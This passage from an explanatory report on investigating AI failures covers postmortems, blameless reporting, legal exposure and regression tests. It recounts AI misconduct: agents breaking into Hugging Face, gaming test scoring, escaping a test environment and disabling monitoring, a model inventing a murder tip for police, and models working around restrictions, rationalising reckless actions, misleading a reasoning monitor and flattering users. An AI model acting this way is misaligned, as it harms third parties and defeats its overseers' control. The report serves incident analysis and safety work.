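For an AI model, the equivalent of a reminder is another line in its instructions. Anthropic tested such a line by replaying one of its 2026 incidents from points where the model was close to a harmful action. A message restating the limits of the task stopped the model immediately in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after the message. Cutting the model's internet connection doesn't become less effective as the model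 takes more turns.

### Three bugs at once

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three faults in the software and hardware that run the models.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong type of server | August 5 | Worse answers for 0.8% of requests to one model, rising to 16% in the worst hour | New routing from September 4 |
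| Misconfigured servers | August 25 | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | Rollback on September 2 |
| New code exposed a fault in a compiler, which translates programs for a particular chip | August 25–26 | The most likely next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Rollbacks on September 4 and 12 |

The faults overlapped and affected different models and platforms, so the complaints contradicted one another. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints surged that day, but staff didn't at first connect them with the change. The company's regular tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

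The third fault went back further, to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the most likely word sometimes disappeared and added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault, which now affected users. Whether that fault appeared depended on which operations ran before it, and even on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

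Anthropic could not reproduce this fault on Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models it suspected were affected, but reversed the change there anyway. This was sensible because the rollback took little effort and Anthropic might never have found proof. Microsoft likewise advises companies to accept that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating a single defect, and not to delay repairs until they are certain of the cause.

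The kind of fault that produces poorer answers could also cause a severe-harm miss, which is a much bigger problem. If a dangerous answer came from one of the wrongly chosen servers, replaying the request on a healthy server would make the complaint look false. The response team should therefore save a record of the hardware and server settings used for the request.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation too. Anthropic restricts when engineers may read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't examine many of the bad answers they were trying to explain. The company has promised tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. More simply, any company can ask a user who complains for permission to open the conversation.

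### When the cause may lie in training

Engineers can restore an old prompt in minutes, but they can't easily remove what a model has learned. To prove that certain training data or rewards caused a failure, they would have to retrain the model without them and compare the two versions. That is very expensive for a large model, and a smaller model used as a substitute may not behave the same way. Several training changes may also combine to cause a failure, as OpenAI suspected when it investigated GPT-4o's flattery.

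Anthropic investigated what in training had caused its 2026 incidents and found no single cause. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 tended to explain away evidence that it was acting on the real internet. Investigators found similar reasoning in records of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. But it did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards did not directly encourage it. Adding training exercises aimed at good conduct made the reasoning rarer, which helps with repair but does not show what originally caused it.

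#### Why the model's explanation is weak evidence

Investigators can also ask the model why it acted as it did, or read the reasoning it wrote while working. Anthropic relied on the models' written reasoning in July 2026, when it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, so the company concluded that they believed it. In September it withdrew that conclusion and regretted making such strong claims based only on what Claude had said it believed.

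Several experiments had changed the investigators' minds. In one, they showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1%. The investigators also inserted stronger signs that the internet was real. At one point in the transcript, this raised the share of replays in which the model mentioned that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the target was a live machine on the public internet stopped it from taking its original route.

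The answers also depended on how investigators asked. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of cases, but in 27% when they described the question as a private note that its operators would not read. Anthropic interprets the results as biased reasoning and recklessness, and they do not establish that the model was lying. Anthropic also warns that edited replays cannot exactly reproduce the original conditions and that AI graders scored many of the answers.

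The right repair depends on whether the model was confused or acted deliberately. A simple filter may be enough for a confused model, but a model that is deliberately evading a restriction will probably get around the filter too. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that the harmful action alone does not show which it was.

Safeguards that read a model's reasoning can be misled by it, just as investigators can. When Anthropic ran its newer safeguards on the old transcripts, it found that a monitor that looked for sabotage and recklessness in the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor wrongly concluded from that reasoning that the systems were simulated. The classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests would have stopped all three incidents that Anthropic had studied in depth.

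### What outside investigators could examine at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing.

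METR's team received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. The team also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. The first set of about 285 transcripts was a poor sample because OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. Investigators who see mainly the agents that attacked can't learn much about why others didn't. After METR noted limits in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a much broader set. The team then traced 100 randomly chosen messages to their senders and estimated that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

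The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises OpenAI's earlier account, in which the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. It also found that the evaluation had contributed to the incident. The evaluation's designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the permitted way. Agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, so hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive.

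METR could not study how the behavior had arisen in training, which is the question that matters most for prevention. OpenAI had limited the investigation to seven questions and to events between June 26 and July 13, and had excluded a later break-in to its own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards and its planned repairs. The investigators also could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had sealed it off, even from its own researchers. Sealing off the model was good containment, but it ruled out the kind of replay that Anthropic performed.

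The team had too much text to read themselves, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind most of the remaining agents. The model made errors that the team overlooked for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was examining. In one case it failed to make clear that an action had been malicious and deceptive. The team couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. A model from another developer would have been a better choice, or at least a useful second reader.

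OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version on the online forum LessWrong, argued that a report produced on these terms was not truly independent, and one wanted access like that of a government accident board. The objection is fair about the scope, but METR published the terms and limits in detail, so readers can see which questions it had no chance to answer.

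OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. Considering the public safeguards is the right kind of test because engineers had switched off some safeguards for the evaluation. METR thought OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions, but it had no mandate to check.

### The false tip that went unnoticed for ten weeks

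An investigation can't begin until someone notices the failure. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police an invented witness account of an unsolved murder. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the false account in its test logs on September 28, 72 days later. The company published the case on October 9. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) says officials criticized the two months it took to report the incident, but Anthropic didn't know about the incident for nearly all of that time.

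The case was one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company sorted the actions into four groups, including cases where Claude submitted sensitive forms it should not have and cases where it worked around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic judged that the actions had done little damage and notified the government agencies involved.

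The immediate cause of the false tip was fairly clear. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms in general. The failure was partly due to this gap in the rules, but the model should not have needed a rule to keep it from making up a witness, and the monitoring missed the submission.

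Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. This is a strong measure by the standard researchers apply to hospitals, at least while it lasts. Adding forms to the list of prohibited actions would have been the weakest available repair.

The company could investigate only because it still had the test logs. If the tip had come from a customer's session, early deletion might have left nothing to find by September 28.

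## Writing a post-mortem without blame

A blameless post-mortem is a written account of an incident that explains why people's actions made sense to them at the time and recommends changes to the system rather than punishment. Logs can show that a reviewer closed a flagged conversation after four minutes, but only the reviewer can explain why, and she will probably say as little as possible if she expects to lose her job over the answer.

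### From aviation to software

In 1975, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began asking pilots and air traffic controllers to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. It promised to waive most penalties, but few people trusted an agency that could also suspend their licences. The FAA handed the scheme to NASA the next year, as Eisenbraun (1980) recounts in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*. NASA had no power to punish anyone, and it received 16,000 reports in under three years.

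The psychologist James Reason later called the attitude behind such schemes a "just culture", in which people feel safe reporting errors but know which behavior is unacceptable. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker developed the idea and criticized what he called the "Bad Apple Theory", the belief that an organization becomes safe by getting rid of careless people.

John Allspaw applied these ideas to software in a 2012 essay for the online marketplace Etsy, where he was an engineer. He describes a cycle that begins when managers punish an engineer for a mistake. Other engineers stop giving details about their work, so managers know less about how they actually work. Faults stay hidden, and more mistakes follow. To break the cycle, Etsy let engineers describe what they had done, seen, expected and assumed without fear of punishment.

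Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in the company's book on keeping large systems running, made this a routine. Teams decide in advance which events require a post-mortem. One common trigger is a failure the monitoring software did not detect. By that standard, a company should write one for every severe-harm miss it learns about from a doctor or a journalist.

### What the document should contain

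Suppose a reviewer at the invented company closes a flag, and ten days later the user poisons a colleague, who survives. The post-mortem could have these parts:

| Part | What it should cover | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Who suffered harm, with numbers or honest estimates | One person spent nine days in hospital; staff have reopened 14 similar cases |
| Timeline | Events, decisions and changes to the system | March 3, 2:10 p.m.: the classifier scores the conversation 915. 2:14 p.m.: a reviewer closes the flag |
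| What people knew | The information, rule and expectations behind each decision | The reviewer saw the last ten messages and took them for fiction |
| Contributing conditions | Everything that made the miss more likely | The screen hid earlier messages; reviewers were expected to clear 60 flags a day |
| What worked | Safeguards that limited the harm | A support agent passed on a relative's complaint within 20 minutes |
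| Actions | One owner, a priority, a date and a way to tell when the work is finished | The review-tools lead changes the screen by April 10 |

Authors can easily leave out what worked. If nobody records that the support agent had a direct line to the incident commander, a manager might later remove it to save money.

Google has senior engineers check each draft for completeness and then shares it widely, without information that could identify a user. In a later chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*, Google recommends prompt publication and praises a post-mortem that staff circulated less than a week after the incident closed. The cause of a severe-harm miss may take longer to find, but the company can interview staff and circulate a timeline within days and add the cause later.

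#### Rewriting a blaming sentence

A first draft about the poisoning might contain this sentence:

> The reviewer carelessly dismissed an obvious threat.

A better version explains the decision:

> The reviewer read the ten messages on the screen, which resembled a scene from a crime story, and closed the flag. The user had named a real colleague 31 messages earlier. Six other reviewers saw the same screen without knowing the outcome, and five of them also closed the flag. The review-tools lead will change the screen by April 10 to show every earlier message that names a person.

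"Carelessly" and "obvious" describe how the decision looks to someone who knows about the poisoning. The new version replaces them with facts that another investigator can check, while still making clear that the reviewer closed the flag. Anyone can also check on April 10 whether the screen has changed. If all six of the other reviewers had escalated the case, the authors should report that too and find out whether this reviewer lacked training or was exhausted.

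Replacing a name with a job title offers little protection in a small team, where everyone knows who was on duty. A reviewer who makes an honest mistake is safe only if managers also don't punish her for it.

### Signs of a bad post-mortem

Google's later chapter compares a real post-mortem with a deliberately bad version. In the incident, engineers reran a failed job that wipes servers due for removal. The software received an empty list of machines, treated it as "no filter", and within minutes erased the disks of a whole class of servers around the world.

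The bad version of the post-mortem blames one engineer, complains of "careless ignorance" and proposes making people less error-prone. The real post-mortem led to limits on how many machines a single operation could affect. A similar failure three years later did far less damage, which Google attributes to those changes.

Several warning signs are easy to spot:

- **"Human error" appears as the cause.** The authors have stopped before asking why the error was easy to make or why nothing caught it.
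- **The action is to "be more careful".** Nobody can tell when that is finished. "Improve the classifier" has the same problem unless the authors add a number.
- **An action has no owner, or four.** Each person can assume that someone else is doing the work.
- **Actions stay open.** Google warns that if a company rewards people only for writing post-mortems, the repairs may never happen. Managers should track the share of actions that staff finish on time and ask whether old causes reappear in new incidents.

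Blame can also return in conversation. In one of Google's examples, a vice president insists that someone must have known about the danger and asks why nobody listened. An engineer suggests asking instead what warning signs there were and why people might have dismissed them.

### Does protection increase reporting?

Incident reports can fall quickly when the people who file them lose protection. In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law forced the aviation regulator to reveal incident reports. By 1998, people were filing half as many reports as in 1996, according to Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*. In the Netherlands, the authorities prosecuted three controllers after a Boeing 767 had to abandon its take-off because a truck was towing another aircraft across the runway. The court found that the controllers shared some blame but did not punish them. Even so, Eurocontrol,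 the European air traffic organization, cites a 50% drop in reporting as a result, according to Moxon.

In 2001, Denmark changed its law so that the aviation regulator had to keep reports confidential and could not prosecute people on the basis of what they reported. Air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004).

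That comparison exaggerates the effect of protection, because the same law made it illegal not to report. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose only from 15 to between 40 and 50, so most of the additional reports concerned other events. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) gives an increase of more than 75% in flight reports, which pilots were already filing under the old system. Dekker and Laursen write that every system that became confidential saw a huge increase in reports, but Denmark is one of their examples.

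#### How much protection people need

The NASA scheme suggests that people don't need complete immunity to report incidents. At first, one report protected everyone involved in an incident from FAA penalties. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to end this. He complained that the agency had been unable to pursue 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, years in which it completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have broken a rule.

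After objections from pilots, controllers and Congress, the FAA settled for narrower protection. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms. The agency can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, and the FAA had found no other violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence.

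Reporting grew anyway, from about 5,000 reports a year in the late 1970s to more than 60,000 by 2012, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2012). More flights and easier filing may explain part of the growth, but the narrower terms didn't destroy the scheme. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard, who ran the NASA scheme, distinguishes between a promise not to use a report against the person who filed it and a promise not to punish the incident at all. Reynard thought the scheme needed the first promise but could succeed without the second.

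An AI company could make the same distinction. It would never use a reviewer's own report as evidence against her, but it could still discipline her if the logs showed that she had closed hundreds of flags without reading them.

In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson expected the better teams to make fewer medication errors, but found that they had higher recorded error rates. She concluded that their members felt safer discussing mistakes, a condition she later called psychological safety. Eight units are too few to prove this, but the result shows why a company shouldn't reward the team that reports the fewest mistakes.

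#### Whether accidents become rarer

The best evidence in these sources that reporting reduces danger comes from Danish private flying. Reports had revealed that aircraft were entering runways when they shouldn't, mainly at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. The regulator ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Christensen's figures show 23 such events in 2002, 52 in 2003, and then a steady fall to nine in 2006.

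This pattern fits a campaign that first made pilots more likely to report the problem and then reduced the problem itself. Total reporting stayed high, at about 3,700 reports a year on average, so the fall probably wasn't just due to people losing interest in reporting. But Christensen gives no comparison with similar airports that had no campaign, and the events were hazards, not crashes.

Reports also led to fixes in the United States. In its first three months, the NASA scheme received 1,464 reports and issued 130 warnings. Billings records 108 responses to the warnings, with action under way in 70 cases. One airport later resurfaced a runway that pilots had reported as dangerously slippery. The scheme's director also credits it with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. These measures very likely made flying safer, but aircraft,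 training and equipment were also improving, so nobody can say how many crashes the reports prevented. Google also claims its post-mortems have reduced outages, but gives no figures in either chapter.

### Objections, and the just-culture reply

Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* assumes that everyone involved had good intentions and acted sensibly on the information they had. This is a useful starting assumption because it leads investigators to look for the information people lacked, but it is sometimes false, so their conclusions shouldn't depend on it. James Reason similarly argues that "no-blame" cultures fail to confront people who knowingly and repeatedly do dangerous things.

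A just culture therefore separates kinds of behavior. The Global Aviation Information Network's report uses four categories from the safety specialist David Marx: error, negligence, recklessness and deliberate violation. A company could apply a similar division to its reviewers:

| Behavior | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A reviewer means to escalate a case but clicks "dismiss" | Support the reviewer and add an undo button |
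| Risk-taking without recognising the danger | A reviewer reads only the last message, as everyone on the team does to meet the daily target | Coach the team, change the target and ask why managers allowed the habit |
| Recklessness | A reviewer knows that some flags are urgent but closes fifty unread to leave early | Discipline |
| Deliberate harm | A reviewer deletes a flag to protect a friend | Dismissal and, where appropriate, a report to the police |

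In difficult cases, investigators can use Reason's substitution test, asking whether an equally qualified and motivated person could have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. If so, blame is probably inappropriate. Reason reports that aviation organizations using such methods have judged only about 10% of the actions that contributed to bad events to be culpable. This figure is a general impression, not a measured rate, but it suggests that most people have little to fear from an honest report.

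The outcome should not affect how a person's conduct is categorized. If two reviewers close similar flags for the same reason and only one of the users later kills someone, the reviewers behaved equally well or badly. Punishing only one of them would teach other reviewers that they can be punished for bad luck.

#### Executives who overrule staff

Blamelessness can protect powerful people too well. An executive who overrules a worried reviewer gets the same benefit of the doubt as the reviewer, but has much more influence over what goes into the post-mortem. For example, when OpenAI decided not to call the police in June 2025, its leaders reportedly rejected the advice of employees who had read the messages.

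The post-mortem should therefore describe an executive's decision in as much detail as a reviewer's, including the advice the executive received, the reasons for rejecting it and any commercial pressure at the time. Someone who doesn't report to that executive should decide whether the decision was reckless. The psychologist Patrick Hudson extended Reason's method to managers in a project for Shell. In his version, managers share the blame when they tolerate workers routinely breaking a rule.

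#### What victims are owed

A victim's family may see "the review process lacked sufficient context" as an attempt to avoid responsibility. They usually want to know what happened, who had the power to prevent it and whether anyone will be held accountable. The company can tell them which decisions its staff made, admit that the organization failed and explain what it has changed, without naming a junior reviewer. The company's promise not to punish staff for honest mistakes doesn't bind a court.

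Discipline should be a separate process with different staff. The Global Aviation Information Network recommends that the people who collect and analyse reports not have the power to punish. If the post-mortem team finds evidence of recklessness, it can refer the case to the disciplinary staff and continue its own work. Employees need to know in advance what will lead to a referral, or they will be guarded in every interview.

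### When candor becomes evidence

A good post-mortem records what people knew and which warnings they missed. A plaintiff's lawyer needs much the same information to show that the harm was foreseeable. US law offers companies only limited protection.

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice but not the underlying facts, so a company can't hide a classifier score by emailing it to a lawyer. A related rule protects documents prepared because a company expects a lawsuit. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had arranged for the report, but the court found that the bank would have needed a similar one anyway. If a company writes a post-mortem after every serious incident, a court could order it to hand one over for the same reason. Restricting a post-mortem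 to lawyers may also keep it from the engineers who have to make the repairs.

Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a later repair to prove negligence or a defect. Otherwise, companies might delay repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault. The rule would probably stop plaintiffs from using OpenAI's revised referral criteria as proof that the old ones were negligent. But plaintiffs may use a repair for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. Many courts also don't apply the rule to the investigation that led to the repair. California's state courts have a similar rule but don't apply it to product-defect claims that don't require proof of negligence.

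#### Protected reporting in aviation and medicine

Aviation protects people who report near misses much better than people who report accidents. NASA tells people not to use its reporting scheme for accidents or crimes, because it must forward those reports with the names attached. Denmark's protection for reporters also excludes accidents. A similar scheme for AI would cover a reviewer who reported almost closing a dangerous case, but not the company's account of a missed case in which somebody died.

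Under a 2005 federal law, American hospitals can send their analyses of errors to registered patient safety organizations. Lawyers generally can't obtain those analyses, even if a patient died, but they can still obtain the patient's medical record. The equivalent for an AI company would be to give plaintiffs the conversation, scores and logs but protect the staff's discussion of what went wrong. The drawback is that the family of someone who died may never read the best explanation of the death.

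AI companies have no comparable protection. The public-records exemptions in California and New York don't stop a plaintiff from demanding the company's internal documents.

#### Whistleblower rules

Whistleblower laws protect employees from their employer, but they don't keep the employer's documents out of court. California's SB 53 bans retaliation against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law itself. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, so a reviewer who complains that the company ignored a planned shooting may not qualify for protection under it. However, California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking. In the EU, the AI Act extends existing whistleblower protection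 to people who report breaches of the Act.

An employee who wants to report poor judgement that broke no law may therefore depend on the company's own promises for protection. A blameless post-mortem gives that employee a way to raise the problem before it becomes a scandal.

#### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. It also alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards. No court has ruled on these claims.

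Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his claim that the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) adds that Bonta cites OpenAI's reports that its agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge, and that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it.

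Other companies' lawyers may conclude that writing less is safer. An engineer who knows that a prosecutor may quote her list of missed warnings has a reason to shorten it. The possible penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how the court counts violations. Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion.

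But secrecy is also part of Bonta's case. He objects to the gap between 80 incidents and 27, and accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. A company that stopped publishing would still be vulnerable, especially if it kept advertising its safeguards. The suit could make companies more careful about promising safety, which would be good, but it could also make their incident reports less frank.

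The court could limit the damage by treating prompt and complete disclosure as a reason for lower penalties. Legislators could go further and adopt the principle behind the NASA scheme. AI companies and their staff would report near misses to a body with no power to punish them. Prosecutors could not use those reports, but they could still rely on logs, witnesses and other evidence they obtained independently.

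## Turning the incident into a regression test

Engineers build a regression test from a past failure and run it before each release to check whether the failure has returned. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, or flattering agreement, when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

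The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had marked with a thumbs-up, which can favour agreeable answers because people often like to hear that they are right. The standard tests looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody named sycophancy as the problem. Managers weighed this unease against the good test results and released the update.

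The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Engineers changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version.

OpenAI explained that the tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance and the mirroring of users' views, but had not yet made that work part of the release process. The company promised to add sycophancy tests. It also made hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. Under that rule, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update.

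### The distress tests and how current models score

OpenAI's work with mental health experts in October 2025 sharply cut poor responses. It also led the company to permanently expand its standard pre-release tests, which already covered self-harm and suicide, to include emotional reliance on the chatbot and emergencies such as psychosis and mania.

Each test set contained more than 1,000 difficult conversations. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 27% of the mental health conversations, and the retrained version in 92%. For emotional reliance, the score rose from 50% to 97%. These figures are weak evidence about ordinary use because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong. The company also used the same written guides to train the model and to define a good answer, so the higher scores may partly reflect the model learning the guides. Clinicians agreed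 on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, which also makes the exact scores less meaningful.

The distress tests do appear in OpenAI's 2026 system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. They are now more demanding. A simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and reacts to its answers, and the score is the share of the model's messages that break no safety rule. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, gives these results:

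| | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

In testing, 9.9% of Sol's messages about self-harm were unsafe, compared with 3.3% of its predecessor's. OpenAI acknowledged that the increase was statistically significant but released the model anyway, because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model on real users. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two results differed.

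As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to good results from live use than to a warning from another source. The live evidence was better this time because OpenAI looked for bad answers and not just for what users liked. But suicidal conversations are rare. Among 100,000 users, about 150 would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If the share of those users receiving an unsafe answer rose from 1% to 3%, three more people would be affected, which is too few to notice. OpenAI did not publish the size of its experiment or a self-harm score that would have stopped the release.

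GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The October system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists the simulated conversations alongside a newer test. Most earlier tests had concentrated on emergencies, so OpenAI worked with more than 80 experts on one that covers a wider range of conversations, according to *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

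A failure can also return in a different product. When OpenAI ran spoken versions of the tests in July 2026, its new voice model scored 0.82 for emotional reliance, down from 0.88 for the previous one, although it improved on self-harm.

Transluce, an independent evaluator, also found progress when it simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of leading models. Newer models responded much better to people in obvious crisis, but sometimes still struggled with fiction and roleplay about suicide.

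Sycophancy is harder to track across system cards. The GPT-5 system card reported sycophancy scores in August 2025, but the August 2026 card has no section on it, and neither do the safety and alignment chapters of the Astra card. OpenAI may still run the test privately, but then the public can't check whether the failure that led to the new release rule has returned.

### Building the test

In the hypothetical drug case, the chatbot overlooked kidney disease that the patient had mentioned 27 messages earlier, and engineers reproduced the dangerous answer in 12% of reruns. They should keep the faulty version and confirm that the new test fails on it, because a test that the faulty version passes can't detect the same fault later. At a 12% failure rate, they need 24 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer.

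Next, the engineers remove private data. The patient's job, town and illness may together identify him even without his name, so rewriting the conversation around an invented patient is safer than just deleting the name. They then run the rewritten conversation on the faulty version again. If the failure rate has fallen from 12% to 1%, the rewrite has changed something that contributed to the failure, perhaps the length of the conversation.

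The test also needs variants that are worded differently but share the cause of the original failure. In this incident, the model lost track of a fact from early in the conversation that made the usual answer dangerous. Engineers should change the illness, the drug, the language, the person asking and the distance between the two messages, because fifty rewordings of the question about kidneys would test little more than the original does. A language model can draft the scenarios, and doctors can check them.

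| Group | Scenarios | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants that engineers may see | 200 | A user mentions liver disease in Spanish and asks about a painkiller 60 messages later | Warn the user and don't recommend the usual dose |
| Variants held back | 300 | A woman asks for her father, who takes a blood thinner | Warn the user and don't recommend the usual dose |
| Harmless counterparts | 300 | A healthy user mentions a friend's kidney disease, then asks about a dose for himself | Answer normally |

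A separate team should write the held-back variants and keep them from the engineers who make the repair. If the repaired system passes 99% of the visible variants but only 80% of the held-back ones, the engineers have fitted their repair to the visible variants. OpenAI uses a similar precaution in one of its jailbreak tests, where half of the attacks come from a model that played no part in producing the training data.

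The test includes harmless counterparts because a model that refuses every question about doses would pass all the dangerous scenarios. The biosecurity group SecureBio measured both kinds of error in OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, nearly five times GPT-5.6 Sol's 1%.

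The company should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results. For the drug case, it could require no dangerous answers in the 300 held-back scenarios and a refusal rate on harmless questions no more than two percentage points above the previous version's. If the system fails, the release software should automatically block the release, and only a named senior manager should be able to override the block, with a written reason.

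After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that can block a model before employees use it. Each regression test needs an owner, who investigates failures and keeps its expected answers correct as medical advice changes.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the repaired system still fails in a share *p* of cases. The chance that it passes *n* independent runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance is only 5%:

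(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If the system passes 300 runs without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. For a limit of 0.1%, they need 3,000 such runs.

A rule that allows no failures will also block many good systems. A system that fails 0.5% of the time is twice as good as the 1% limit requires, but it has only a 22% chance of passing 300 runs in a row. The company can allow a few failures if it runs more tests:

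| Failures allowed | Runs needed for "below 1%" | Runs needed for "below 0.1%" | Chance that a system twice as good as the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 10 | 1,700 | 17,000 | 76% |

Engineers have to choose a row in advance. If they choose the first and repeat the test when it fails, a system that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing on the first attempt but a 14% chance of passing within three attempts.

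#### Why repeating one prompt isn't enough

The formula holds only if the runs are independent. Three hundred runs of the original conversation are good evidence about that conversation, but weak evidence about conversations with other patients. Suppose the repair works in 95% of scenarios and always fails in the other 5%. If engineers pick one scenario at random and run it 300 times, they have a 95% chance of seeing no failures. If they run 30 scenarios ten times each, the chance is still 21%. If they run 300 different scenarios once each, they will almost certainly find the problem.

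Survey statisticians use a formula that fits cases between these extremes. If engineers run each scenario *m* times, and the results for the same scenario have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* runs are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

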